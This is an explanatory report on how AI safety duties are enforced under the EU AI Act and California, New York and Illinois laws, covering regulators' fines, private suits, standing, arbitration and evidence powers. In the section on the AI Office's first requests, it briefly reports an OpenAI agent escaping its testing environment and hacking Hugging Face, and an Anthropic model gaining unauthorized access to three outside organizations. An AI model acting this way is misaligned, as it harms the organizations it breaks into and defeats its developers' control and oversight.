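# Enforcing AI safety duties: fines by regulators and lawsuits by private parties

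## The two routes and the AI laws that use them

Since 2024, the European Union and three US states have passed laws that impose safety duties on the companies building the most capable AI models. A safety duty is a legal requirement to assess, reduce, document or report risks of harm. Most safety duties fall on the developer, the company that trains a model and makes it available (EU law calls it the "provider"). Others fall on the deployer, a company that offers the public a product, such as a companion chatbot, that runs on a model.

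A legislature can leave the enforcement of an AI safety duty to the state or to private parties. Under public enforcement, a state body investigates the company and then imposes a penalty itself or asks a court to impose one, as in European competition law. Under a private right of action, a statute entitles a private party, usually someone the breach has injured, to sue. Any damages go to that party rather than to the state. A legislature can also combine the two, as many American consumer protection statutes do.

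Suppose a developer promises in a published safety plan to test every new model for its usefulness in making biological weapons, then releases a model without running the test. California's attorney general can sue over the broken promise immediately, even if nobody has been harmed. The state's statute on such plans gives ordinary residents no right to sue. If somebody later uses the model in an attack, the victims can sue under general liability law, but they will have to show that the missing test contributed to their injuries.

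### Three kinds of private suit

Arguments about whether people should be able to sue AI companies often conflate three legal claims that require quite different things of the person suing.

A tort claim is a claim for compensation under general liability law. It needs no AI statute and remains available alongside the new AI laws. The claimant may allege negligence (the company failed to take reasonable care) or product liability (the company supplied a defective product). Either way, the claimant must prove a loss and that the company's fault or the defect caused it (causation). In the EU, the revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, expressly counts software as a product.

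In a statutory claim for actual loss, the statute defines the company's duty, so the claimant does not have to persuade a court what a reasonable developer would have done. The claimant must still prove that the breach caused a loss and how large the loss was, because compensation is limited to that amount.

A legislature can set a fixed sum per violation, called statutory damages, that a claimant can collect without proving the size of the loss. Statutory damages suit breaches where each person's loss would otherwise be too small or too hard to measure to justify a lawsuit.

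California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, combines the two statutory claims. Under the California Legislature's *SB243*, a person who suffers "injury in fact as a result of a violation" may seek both an injunction (a court order to stop the violation) and damages. In early 2026, the California Senate Judiciary Committee summarized the law as allowing damages of actual loss or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus reasonable legal fees. The fixed sum means claimants don't have to put a dollar value on their injury. They must still show that they were injured and that the violation caused it, so a user who merely notices that a required warning is missing would probably have no case. Even with that limit, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* highlighted the right to sue for its "potential implications for significant damage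 claims" when the governor signed the law.

State laws on frontier models, the largest and most capable ones, treat tort claims differently from claims for breach of the statute itself. New York's RAISE Act provides that it creates no private right of action and that it does not limit "any rights or remedies under existing law". An injured person therefore cannot sue for breach of the Act but keeps any tort claim that existing law allows. Illinois's law has the same two provisions. California's SB 53 does not expressly bar private suits, but it reserves its penalty to the attorney general and preserves existing remedies in similar wording. None of the three laws makes a developer immune from claims by people it has injured.

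### Before harm and after it

A public enforcer can act on the breach itself. Under SB 53, a large developer can face a penalty if it fails to publish or transmit a compliant document, makes a misleading statement about risk, fails to report an incident, or fails to follow its own safety framework (California Legislature, *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15*). The attorney general does not have to show that any of these violations hurt anyone.

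Compensation is paid only after harm occurs, but its defenders expect the prospect of paying to make companies careful in advance. That is a reasonable hope for ordinary injuries, but a weaker one for the events that frontier laws mainly address. All three states define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's or user's control. Victims can claim compensation only after such an incident has happened, and the developer may owe more than it owns.

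Both public enforcement and private suits can serve to prevent harm or to compensate for it. An individual who sues under SB 243 can ask for an injunction against further violations, although only after suffering an injury. California's failed SB 1047 would have let the attorney general seek damages after a disaster. Who enforces a duty and when they may step in are separate choices, and legislatures have combined them in different ways.

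### Administrative fines and civil penalties

Public enforcers also differ in how they impose penalties. A regulator can impose an administrative fine by its own decision, and the company must pay unless it persuades a court to cancel or reduce the fine. The European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose AI models this way, subject to review by the Court of Justice of the European Union. A civil penalty comes from a court. The enforcer must file a lawsuit, prove the violation and ask the judge for a sum, and the company owes nothing until the judge agrees. Having to sue is a real burden for an attorney general with many statutes to enforce and a limited staff.

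A penalty that a statute calls civil may in substance be an administrative fine. New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the final text of the RAISE Act, provides for both court-imposed penalties and administrative fines, and calls both civil. The attorney general may sue a large developer that breaks the main safety duties. Separately, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services may, after notice and a hearing, levy a daily penalty on a developer that operates without filing a statement of its identity and ownership or that files a false one. That penalty is in substance an administrative fine because no judge has to approve it first. Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* follows the same pattern with a different agency. In both states, the agency can punish registration defects by itself but must leave breaches of the main safety duties to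 the attorney general and the courts.

### Which law takes which route

California, New York and Illinois had enacted frontier AI laws by October 2026, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The table compares these laws with the EU's rules and with SB 243, which covers a different product but is an example of an AI statute with a private right of action.

| Law | Main safety duties | Who enforces them, and how | Private suit for breach of the duties | Position in December 2026 |
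|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose AI models | Technical documentation and a copyright policy; for the most capable models also evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity | European Commission, acting through its AI Office, by administrative fine | The Act creates no claim for damages | Commission has had the power to fine since 2 August 2026 |
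| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents; make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Attorney general, by suing for a civil penalty | None, apart from an employee's claim over retaliation for whistleblowing | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Nearly the same as SB 53, plus registration with a state office | Attorney general, by suing for a civil penalty; the state office fines registration failures | Statute expressly creates none | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
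| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Nearly the same as SB 53, plus registration and a yearly independent audit | Attorney general, by suing for a civil penalty; the state emergency agency fines registration failures | Statute expressly creates none | Registration from January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots must give users certain disclosures and take measures against risks such as suicide | Injured person, by suing for an injunction and damages | Yes | In force since 1 January 2026; a September 2026 law expands the child-protection rules |

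The European duties are broader than the American ones on most points. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found that the EU covers more models and more kinds of harm than any US state. The EU's heavier duties begin at 10^25 computing operations in training, a tenth of the American threshold, and the AI Office can also designate smaller models. The Act states these duties in general terms, and a voluntary code of practice gives more detail for companies that sign it.

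The states instead let developers write much of the standard themselves. In California, a large frontier developer is one that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. It must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what it does when a model crosses them and how it protects the model from theft. The full text of the law, archived as *California SB 53* (2025) in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, sets no minimum level of safety that the framework must reach. An attorney general enforcing it therefore compares a company's conduct with the company's own promises. This makes for a clearer case than arguing over what safety requires, but it leaves few grounds for action against a company that promised little.

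SB 53 requires every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to report critical safety incidents, publish basic facts about each new model and refrain from misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Its penalty clause, however, covers only large frontier developers, so a company below the $500 million revenue threshold faces no civil penalty under the statute for breaching these duties. New York and Illinois copied this drafting. The gap may not matter much as long as the most capable models come from very large companies, but there is no private right of action to fill it.

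Illinois went furthest of the three states. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies the yearly audit as the main difference between its law and the other two. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The attorney general can sue a developer just for failing to commission an audit. In New York, the version to read is the amendment that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in 2026, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) describes as the final form of the law. Summaries from 2025 often describe an earlier bill with different terms.

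SB 243 is changing too. On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. According to Eichen and Leong's *Adam's Law* (2026), the new law will require chatbot operators to determine every user's age or else give everyone the protections meant for minors. The table shows the private right of action as enacted in SB 243.

### How California dropped its liability provisions

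California's present law grew out of a much stricter bill, SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. The bill relied on public enforcement from early on. Its April draft, California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024), would have let the attorney general recover a civil penalty for "a violation of these provisions" and set up a Frontier Model Division in state government to receive incident reports.

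The bill had changed in several ways by the time it reached the governor's desk. According to the *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025), it would have required developers to hire outside auditors and to adopt safety protocols before training a model, including the ability to shut it down completely. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The trigger for penalties had narrowed since April to cases where a model caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. The penalty would have risen with the cost of the computing power used in training. The attorney general could also have sought injunctions, monetary damages and punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate.

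SB 1047's liability provisions, which were later dropped, would have exposed developers to very large claims, but the state would have brought those claims. The bill is therefore a poor example of legislators considering private lawsuits and rejecting them.

Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, after what CSIS calls significant industry pushback. He objected to its scope, saying that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialized ones might be as dangerous, and that it did not consider where a company used a system. He sounded sympathetic to enforcement, writing that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". He then commissioned a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. Its report, published in June 2025, addressed transparency, incident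 reporting, independent evaluation and which developers a law should cover.

Wiener built SB 53 on that report. Three advocacy groups, Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, sponsored the bill, and the developer Anthropic supported it. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it outright, while the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless amended. The legislature amended the bill repeatedly. According to the committee, by September 2025 the amendments had removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered. They had also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, added an exception for statements that developers made reasonably and in good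 faith, and removed whistleblower protection for contractors.

The committee explained these cuts only as answers to "opposition concerns" in general, so it is hard to say which group won which change. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, a San Francisco Public Press article, Winshell (2025) attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry, which fits the list of opponents. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025 (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

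SB 1047 in its last form would have allowed very large penalties, but mostly only once serious harm had occurred or was imminent. SB 53 allows modest penalties for a broken promise or a missing report, even when there is no danger. It is not obvious whether the attorney general can do more with small penalties available early or large ones available late. According to CSIS, the most burdensome state proposals have failed, while those that resemble what leading companies already do have become law. This pattern suggests that the attorney general's role survived because the companies could accept it.

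The four frontier regimes, including the EU's, all leave enforcement of their safety duties to public authorities. Private claimants have a statutory route only in neighbouring fields such as companion chatbots. Whether public enforcement was the better choice depends on which route more reliably makes developers meet their duties, and that depends largely on the evidence each route needs. A regulator has to discover a breach that may have hurt nobody and may be recorded only in the developer's own files. An injured person knows about the injury from the start but has to trace it to something the developer did or failed to do.

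## Who may start a case, and at what point

No one can gather evidence until they have the legal right to start a case. Private parties face more obstacles at this stage than public enforcers do, because most have to wait for an injury and some have signed away their right to go to court.

### What can prompt the Commission to act

*Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (Springlex) gives only the European Commission the power to enforce the AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *Recital 162*, the AI Office can investigate on its own initiative, after monitoring the market, or at the request of a national market surveillance authority (a product safety regulator), which cannot bring its own case against the developer.

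As under California's SB 53, the European Commission can impose a fine before anyone has been harmed. The Commission's *Article 101* lists the grounds: infringing the Act intentionally or negligently, failing to answer the Commission's requests properly, failing to carry out measures it has asked for, and refusing it access to a model.

The Act also lets outsiders bring problems to the AI Office, through channels that differ by group. One channel is for a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, who may not work for AI developers. Under activeMind.legal's *Article 90*, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the criteria for the systemic-risk class. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a majority of the panel's members to support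 an alert, which means 31 votes on a full panel. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to use its powers, and it may close the alert without acting.

Companies that build products on someone else's model, such as a firm selling a legal research tool, have their own right to complain. The Act calls them downstream providers. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 89* requires their complaints to set out the facts, the provisions concerned and the reasons for suspecting a breach. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), a complaint can concern any of the duties on general-purpose models, including the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The Commission must hear the complainant's views before it drops proceedings that it opened after a complaint.

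It is doubtful that many companies will use this right. Complainants must give their names. According to PPC Land, the Commission keeps the personal data for ten years after closing the file, and the accused developer can see the file when defending itself. A small firm that depends on one supplier's model has good reason not to complain. It is also more likely to notice missing technical documentation, which it needs for its own product, than a missing assessment of biological weapons risk.

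Article 85, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85 Right to Lodge a Complaint with a Market Surveillance Authority*, gives members of the public a broader right. Any person or organization with grounds to suspect an infringement may complain to a market surveillance authority, though these authorities do not enforce the rules on models. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Decoded*, a law firm's note, concludes that the complainant does not seem to need a specific interest in the matter or to have suffered any damage.

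The European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* accepts complaints only about AI systems that the AI Office supervises. These are mainly products that a developer builds on its own model, and AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. The tool expressly excludes Articles 53 to 55, which contain the duties on general-purpose models. A member of the public can therefore use it to complain about a chatbot, but not about the developer's failure to assess the underlying model. Anyone can still write to the AI Office, which may act on the information, but they gain no role in the case.

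Even for AI systems, the rules favor a national authority over an individual. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, requires the AI Office to tell a national authority within four months whether it will act on the authority's request. Article 85 of the Act sets no such deadline for individual complaints.

Employees may be the most useful source of information about breaches inside a company. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets people with a professional connection to a model developer anonymously report violations, attach documents and answer follow-up questions. Unlike the general complaint form, it covers the duties concerning models.

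The AI Office's early cases seem to have started without a complaint or a panel alert. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report, describes requests to the two companies about incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. The AI Office sent the requests after finding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, and nothing in this account suggests that a complaint or an alert played a part.

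Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, so a company could argue that an agent under test is also excluded. On 6 December 2026 the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic and could open formal proceedings that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

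### How early the Commission can step in, and how late

The European Commission usually starts by talking to the developer. Its document *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical compliance dialogues the AI Office's "first tool of choice" and says the Commission may turn to its formal powers when the dialogues are not sufficient.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the formal procedure. The Commission can use its investigative powers before it opens proceedings. Once it has opened them, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written answer before imposing a fine.

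Article 5 of this regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before opening proceedings, but only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning that on a first look the developer appears to have broken the law. The measures can include keeping a model off the market, so the Commission could in principle block a release before the model has harmed anyone.

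This power may be open to challenge. The Commission created it in an implementing regulation, which may only fill in the details of the Act. The provision on fines authorizes the Commission to adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards", and a developer could argue that an order to keep a model off the market goes well beyond that. The European Commission's *Article 93* provides a firmer basis for slower action. The Commission may request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a developer that fails to comply. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier mentioned these options publicly on 11 September 2026 when asked about OpenAI's agents.

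The Commission has five years from the day of the conduct to impose a fine. If the conduct continues, the five years begin when it stops. Under Article 10 of the implementing regulation, every investigative step by the Commission, including a request for information or an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts the period. The total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time when a case is before the Court of Justice.

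Suppose a developer releases a model in January 2027 without the required risk assessment and completes one in March 2028. If a court treats the omission as continuing conduct, the Commission has until March 2033 to impose a fine. A request for information in January 2033 would extend that deadline to January 2038, and no further request could extend it past March 2038. The Commission is preparing similar rules for the AI systems it supervises. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a draft under which six kinds of investigative step would restart the period.

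California's attorney general may have much less time to sue. SB 53 sets no limitation period for its civil penalty, so California's general one-year limit on suits for statutory penalties owed to the state would probably apply. SB 53 also has no equivalent of the Commission's interim measures.

### Standing in American courts

A private claimant in the United States needs a cause of action, meaning a law that entitles them to sue. The three states' frontier laws do not provide one for breach of their safety duties. The claimant also needs standing, meaning a sufficient personal injury or interest in the case. A legislature could later let people sue over a missing safety test, but they would still need standing in federal court because the Constitution requires it.

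Article III of the US Constitution limits federal courts to "cases" and "controversies". The Supreme Court takes this to mean that a claimant must have an injury that is concrete, personal to them, and either actual or imminent. The defendant's conduct must have caused the injury, and a court order must be able to remedy it.

In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), the Court considered whether a statutory violation alone gives a person standing to sue. Thomas Robins had sued a people-search website whose profile of him wrongly described him as wealthy, married and holding a graduate degree. The Fair Credit Reporting Act allowed statutory damages of $100 to $1,000 for a willful violation. The Court held that Congress can help define which injuries count, but that a procedural violation without concrete harm does not give standing. Its example was publishing a wrong zip code. The Court sent the case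 back without deciding whether Robins had standing, and the appeals court later held that he did.

*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) applied the rule to a risk of harm. The credit bureau TransUnion had flagged thousands of people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. It had sent misleading reports about 1,853 of the 8,185 class members to businesses, and the Court held that these people had suffered a concrete injury. The other 6,332 had the same false alert in their files, but TransUnion had not sent it to anyone during the period in question. The Court held, by five votes to four, that they could not claim damages for it. Justice Brett Kavanaugh compared them to a woman who drives home just ahead of a reckless driver and arrives safely, and so has been exposed to a risk but has no injury to sue over.

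Releasing a model without a required safety test looks a lot like reckless driving in this sense. Suppose Congress entitled every American to $1,000 whenever a developer did so. Unless the model later harmed them, almost all the claimants would be in the woman's position, and a federal court would dismiss their claims for damages.

Under *TransUnion*, a person can still seek an injunction against a risk that is imminent and substantial enough. The Court did not decide whether distress at knowing about a risk could support a claim for damages. Some lower courts have since allowed claims for distress and expense after data thefts. In *Clemens v. ExecuPharm* (2022), a federal appeals court let a former employee sue after hackers published her stolen data, because she faced a substantial risk of identity theft and that risk had already caused her distress and expense. A general fear of what an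 AI model might do is much further from an actual event.

To get an injunction, a plaintiff would also have to give some evidence of how large the risk is. In 2006 the federal appeals court in Washington let an environmental group challenge a rule on an ozone-depleting pesticide, because an expert estimated that the rule would cause skin cancer in two to four of the group's nearly 500,000 members. The risk was small, but the estimate had a scientific basis. Estimates of catastrophic risk from AI vary widely, and courts would probably find them speculative.

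State courts do not have to follow Article III. Justice Clarence Thomas observed in his *TransUnion* dissent that the ruling might leave state courts as the only place to bring such claims. North Carolina's supreme court held in 2021 that the state constitution requires no injury in fact when the legislature has created a right to sue. A California appeals court was stricter in *Limon v. Circle K Stores* (2022). It dismissed a claim under the federal credit statute at issue in *TransUnion* because the claimant had suffered no concrete injury. New York's courts also generally require an injury.

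Whether someone can sue in state court therefore depends largely on how the legislature words the right to sue. Some state statutes let people sue without any injury beyond the violation itself. California's SB 243 on companion chatbots instead requires an "injury in fact", the phrase federal courts use, so choosing a state court does little to ease the injury requirement for a claimant.

### Arbitration clauses and class-action waivers

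A user who has standing may still be unable to go to court. Many consumer contracts contain an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator, and a class-action waiver, which stops customers from combining their claims. OpenAI's 2024 terms of use for American customers contained both.

Courts generally enforce such terms under the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court set aside a California rule against many class-action waivers in consumer contracts. Two years later, in *American Express v. Italian Colors*, it enforced a waiver even though proving an individual claim would cost more than the claimant could win. A waiver can end small claims, because hardly anyone will arbitrate over a $20 subscription. It matters less for claims over death or serious injury, which are large enough to pursue individually.

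Arbitration clauses depend on consent, so they do not normally bind a bystander who never accepted the developer's terms. A hospital that loses its records to an AI-assisted cyberattack can sue the developer in court even if the attacker had agreed to arbitrate. Ordinary contract law makes exceptions, for example when the bystander tries to enforce other parts of the same contract. But most victims of the catastrophic incidents that frontier laws address would have no contract with the developer.

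Arbitration agreements do not bind public enforcers either. The Supreme Court held in *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002) that an employee's arbitration agreement did not prevent a federal agency from suing the employer, even for relief that would go to the employee. An attorney general can likewise sue a developer whose customers have all agreed to arbitrate.

Under an EU directive on unfair contract terms, clauses that force consumers into arbitration may be unfair, and a court can refuse to apply them. European claimants are more likely to have trouble finding a legal basis for their claim.

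### Representative actions by consumer bodies

The AI Act creates no claim for damages, but it does give consumer organizations a way to sue. Directive 2020/1828 requires every EU country to let approved bodies, typically consumer associations, sue companies whose breaches of certain EU laws harm or may harm consumers' collective interests. The European Commission's *Article 110* adds the AI Act to the laws covered, and the 2026 amending regulation made this addition apply from 27 July 2026.

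A consumer body can seek an injunction without proving that any consumer suffered a loss or that the company was at fault. A representative action is therefore the only private route described here that clearly does not require an injury. A consumer body can also seek compensation for consumers, but only where EU or national law already entitles them to it.

It is less clear whether consumer bodies can use the directive to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. Article 110 lists the whole AI Act with no exception for these duties, which suggests civil courts may rule on them. A developer would reply that the Commission has exclusive power to enforce them, and might add that assessing chemical weapons risk protects people as members of the public rather than as consumers. Consumer bodies would have a stronger case over risks to people who use the model, such as manipulation or encouragement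 of self-harm.

### Claims for breach of a protective law

National law may also let an individual claim damages when someone breaks a public safety rule. Under section 823(2) of the German Civil Code, a person can claim compensation from someone who intentionally or negligently breaks a law meant to protect the claimant. To decide whether a law qualifies, German courts ask whether it protects individuals as well as the general public, and whether a right to damages would fit the wider system of liability.

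A 2023 ruling by the Court of Justice, *QB v Mercedes-Benz Group* (C-100/21), made such claims easier in at least one field. The buyer of a used diesel car claimed that its software unlawfully reduced emission control in cold weather. Germany's highest civil court had held that the EU approval rules for cars did not protect buyers' financial interests. The Court of Justice disagreed, finding that the certificate of conformity, in which a manufacturer assures each buyer that the car meets EU rules, created a direct link between manufacturer and buyer. The German court then allowed buyers to claim 5 to 15 percent of the purchase price, even if the manufacturer had only been negligent.

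Wolters Kluwer's *The AI Act provisions relating to copyright* argues that section 823(2) should also cover the AI Act's duties to respect copyright holders' refusal to let developers use their work and to publish a summary of training data. It reasons that EU law favors private claims where they make a rule more effective, and that the authorities cannot realistically track every violation. Copyright holders are also an identifiable group, and the recitals mention them specifically.

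The argument about effectiveness applies at least as well to safety duties. One regulator cannot check everything developers do, and the AI Act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, all of which belong to individuals.

The argument about a direct link is harder to apply to risk assessment. A developer does not give each user a certificate confirming that it has assessed systemic risks, and bystanders have no relationship with the developer at all. The Act also defines systemic risk by its effects on the EU market and on society at large, which suggests that the duty is meant to protect the general public. In *Schmitt* (2017), a case about defective breast implants, the Court of Justice held that rules intended to protect patients do not automatically entitle them to damages from the body that certified the manufacturer. A German court therefore seems more likely to accept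 such a claim for the copyright duties than for risk assessment.

Even if this argument succeeded, the claimant could only get compensation for an actual loss. German courts can also grant injunctions against threatened breaches of a protective law, but the claimant would still have to show that the duty protects them personally. The Wolters Kluwer analysis mentions unfair competition law as an alternative. That could let a rival developer sue a company that saves money by ignoring the rules.

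### A skipped risk assessment

Suppose a large developer releases a model in Europe and the United States without a required assessment of systemic risk, and nobody is hurt.

The Commission can investigate a missing assessment immediately and eventually impose a fine. An employee can report the omission anonymously, and a downstream company can file a complaint. The scientific panel might find it harder to act, because it must suspect a concrete risk from the model, and a missing document does not prove one. The Commission would have a similar problem ordering interim measures. It could argue that nobody can rule out serious damage without an assessment, but a developer could reasonably respond by pointing to a long record of safe releases.

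California's attorney general has a case if the developer's own published framework promised the assessment, and perhaps not otherwise.

An ordinary American user has no claim under SB 53 and no injury to support a negligence suit. A paying customer might have a claim if the developer had advertised the assessment. The California Supreme Court held in *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011) that people who bought locks because of a false "Made in U.S.A." label had lost money and could sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law. A customer who subscribed because of a false safety claim could argue the same, but an arbitration clause might keep the case out of court. The Unfair Competition Law also sometimes lets people who have lost money sue over a breach of another statute, even if that statute gives them no right to sue. It is unclear whether a court would allow this for SB 53.

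In Europe, a consumer body could ask a national court to order the developer to carry out the assessment. It would have to persuade the court that the duty protects consumers and that a civil court may enforce it alongside the Commission. It would also have to learn that the developer had not done the assessment, but the AI Act does not require developers to publish their assessments.

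## How a regulator obtains evidence

A regulator can check whether a developer did a risk assessment by ordering the developer to hand it over, while a consumer body may never learn that it was skipped. The European Commission has had similar powers in competition cases since 1962, and the law firm Orrick (2024) used those cases to draw lessons about the Commission's new powers over AI developers. The AI Act gives the Commission only some of its competition powers, but adds the power to test the product itself.

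### The competition model

Regulation 1/2003 sets out how the Commission investigates cartels and abuses of market power. Article 18 lets it ask any company for information, including the suspect's customers and competitors. A company may ignore a "simple request", but the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. If the Commission requests the information by formal decision, the company must reply. The Court of Justice held in *Orkem v Commission* (1989) that even then, a company must supply facts and documents but need not answer questions that would make it admit an infringement.

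A letter gives a dishonest company time to destroy evidence. Article 20 therefore lets inspectors arrive at a company's offices unannounced, search its paper and electronic records, take copies, seal rooms and ask employees to explain what they find. They can also search a director's home if a national court authorizes it. During an inspection of International Flavors & Fragrances in 2023, a senior employee deleted WhatsApp messages exchanged with a competitor, and the Commission later fined the company €15.9 million.

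The Commission can also interview people and record their statements, but under Article 19 only if they agree. It cannot summon a reluctant witness.

Many cartel cases begin with a confession. Under the Commission's 2006 leniency notice, the first company to reveal a secret cartel pays no fine if its evidence allows a targeted inspection or proves the infringement. Companies that come forward later can have their fines cut by up to half. Leniency works because every member of a cartel has reason to fear that another will confess first. The truck maker MAN applied for leniency in September 2010, and inspectors visited truck makers' offices the following January. In 2016 the Commission fined four other truck makers €2.93 billion, while MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion.

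### Which of these powers the AI Office has

The AI Office, acting for the Commission, can demand documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose model under Article 91 of the AI Act, and it can test the model under Article 92. The 2026 amendments postponed the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems, but as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted during the negotiations, that delay does not directly affect these powers.

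Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request the documentation that the Act requires developers to draw up, and any other information needed to assess compliance. This power applies only to the developer. The AI Office can ask a hacked company for its server logs, or a cloud provider for records of a training run, but neither has to help, whereas a competition investigator could compel both.

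A developer that fails to comply with a request for information under the AI Act can be fined. The maximum fine is the same as for breaking a safety duty, so a developer gains little by withholding evidence of a breach. In a competition case, the maximum fine for refusing information is a tenth of the maximum for the infringement. Competition law also has a "simple request for information", which a company may ignore. The AI Office used that heading on its first requests, according to Mätzler, but the AI Act has no optional requests.

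The AI Office has no power to enter a model developer's premises or search its files, so it depends heavily on the developer's own account. In a November 2026 open letter to EU leaders, signatories including the think tank The Future Society and the computer scientist Stuart Russell objected that the most demanding duties rest on companies' self-declarations. They wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results (summarized in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

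Inspections would probably help less in AI cases than in European cartel cases, because OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, where the Commission cannot conduct searches. It might still get some records through a company's European offices. In 2024 the EU's General Court declined to suspend a demand that the European subsidiaries of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, give inspectors access to employees' mailboxes held in China. That was an interim ruling under a law on foreign subsidies, so it is only weak evidence of what a court would allow.

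The AI Office has wider powers over AI systems, such as a chatbot that a developer builds on its own model. For these it acts as a market surveillance authority, which can carry out unannounced inspections under EU product safety law. According to a Council of the EU paper on the 2026 amendments, the AI Office must then cooperate with the national authorities. No court has ruled on whether evidence from inspecting a chatbot could support a case about the underlying model.

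The Act has no counterpart to Article 19 on interviews, so the AI Office has no specific power to take formal statements from employees. Employees can still volunteer information.

The Act has no leniency scheme either. The Commission must take a developer's commitments into account when it sets a fine, including those in a code of practice, but a company that confesses has no guarantee of a lower fine. Copying the leniency scheme used for cartels would achieve little, because a company that has skipped its own safety test has no accomplice who might confess first. Its employees could reveal the omission, but they need protection from retaliation more than a reduced fine.

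The AI Office has an advantage over a competition investigator because it can test for itself whether a model helps with a cyberattack, instead of relying on the developer's report. Until August 2026 it could do so only if the company agreed, as The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* pointed out when OpenAI offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model. Access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos was more contentious. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quoted a Commission spokesman as saying that once the enforcement powers started, "we will ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access".

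The AI Office needs internal records to find out whether a developer assessed a model before release and whether managers ignored the result. Testing the model cannot establish either, though it shows what the model can do and perhaps that the developer's assessment was wrong.

### From the first request to a decision

Before sending a formal request for information, the AI Office may hold a discussion with the developer, which the Act calls a structured dialogue. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The developer's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the developer remains responsible for what they write. The scientific panel can ask the Commission to send a request if the panel needs the information for its work.

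If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, the AI Office can evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. For a systemic-risk investigation, it doesn't have to show that the answers to its earlier questions were insufficient.

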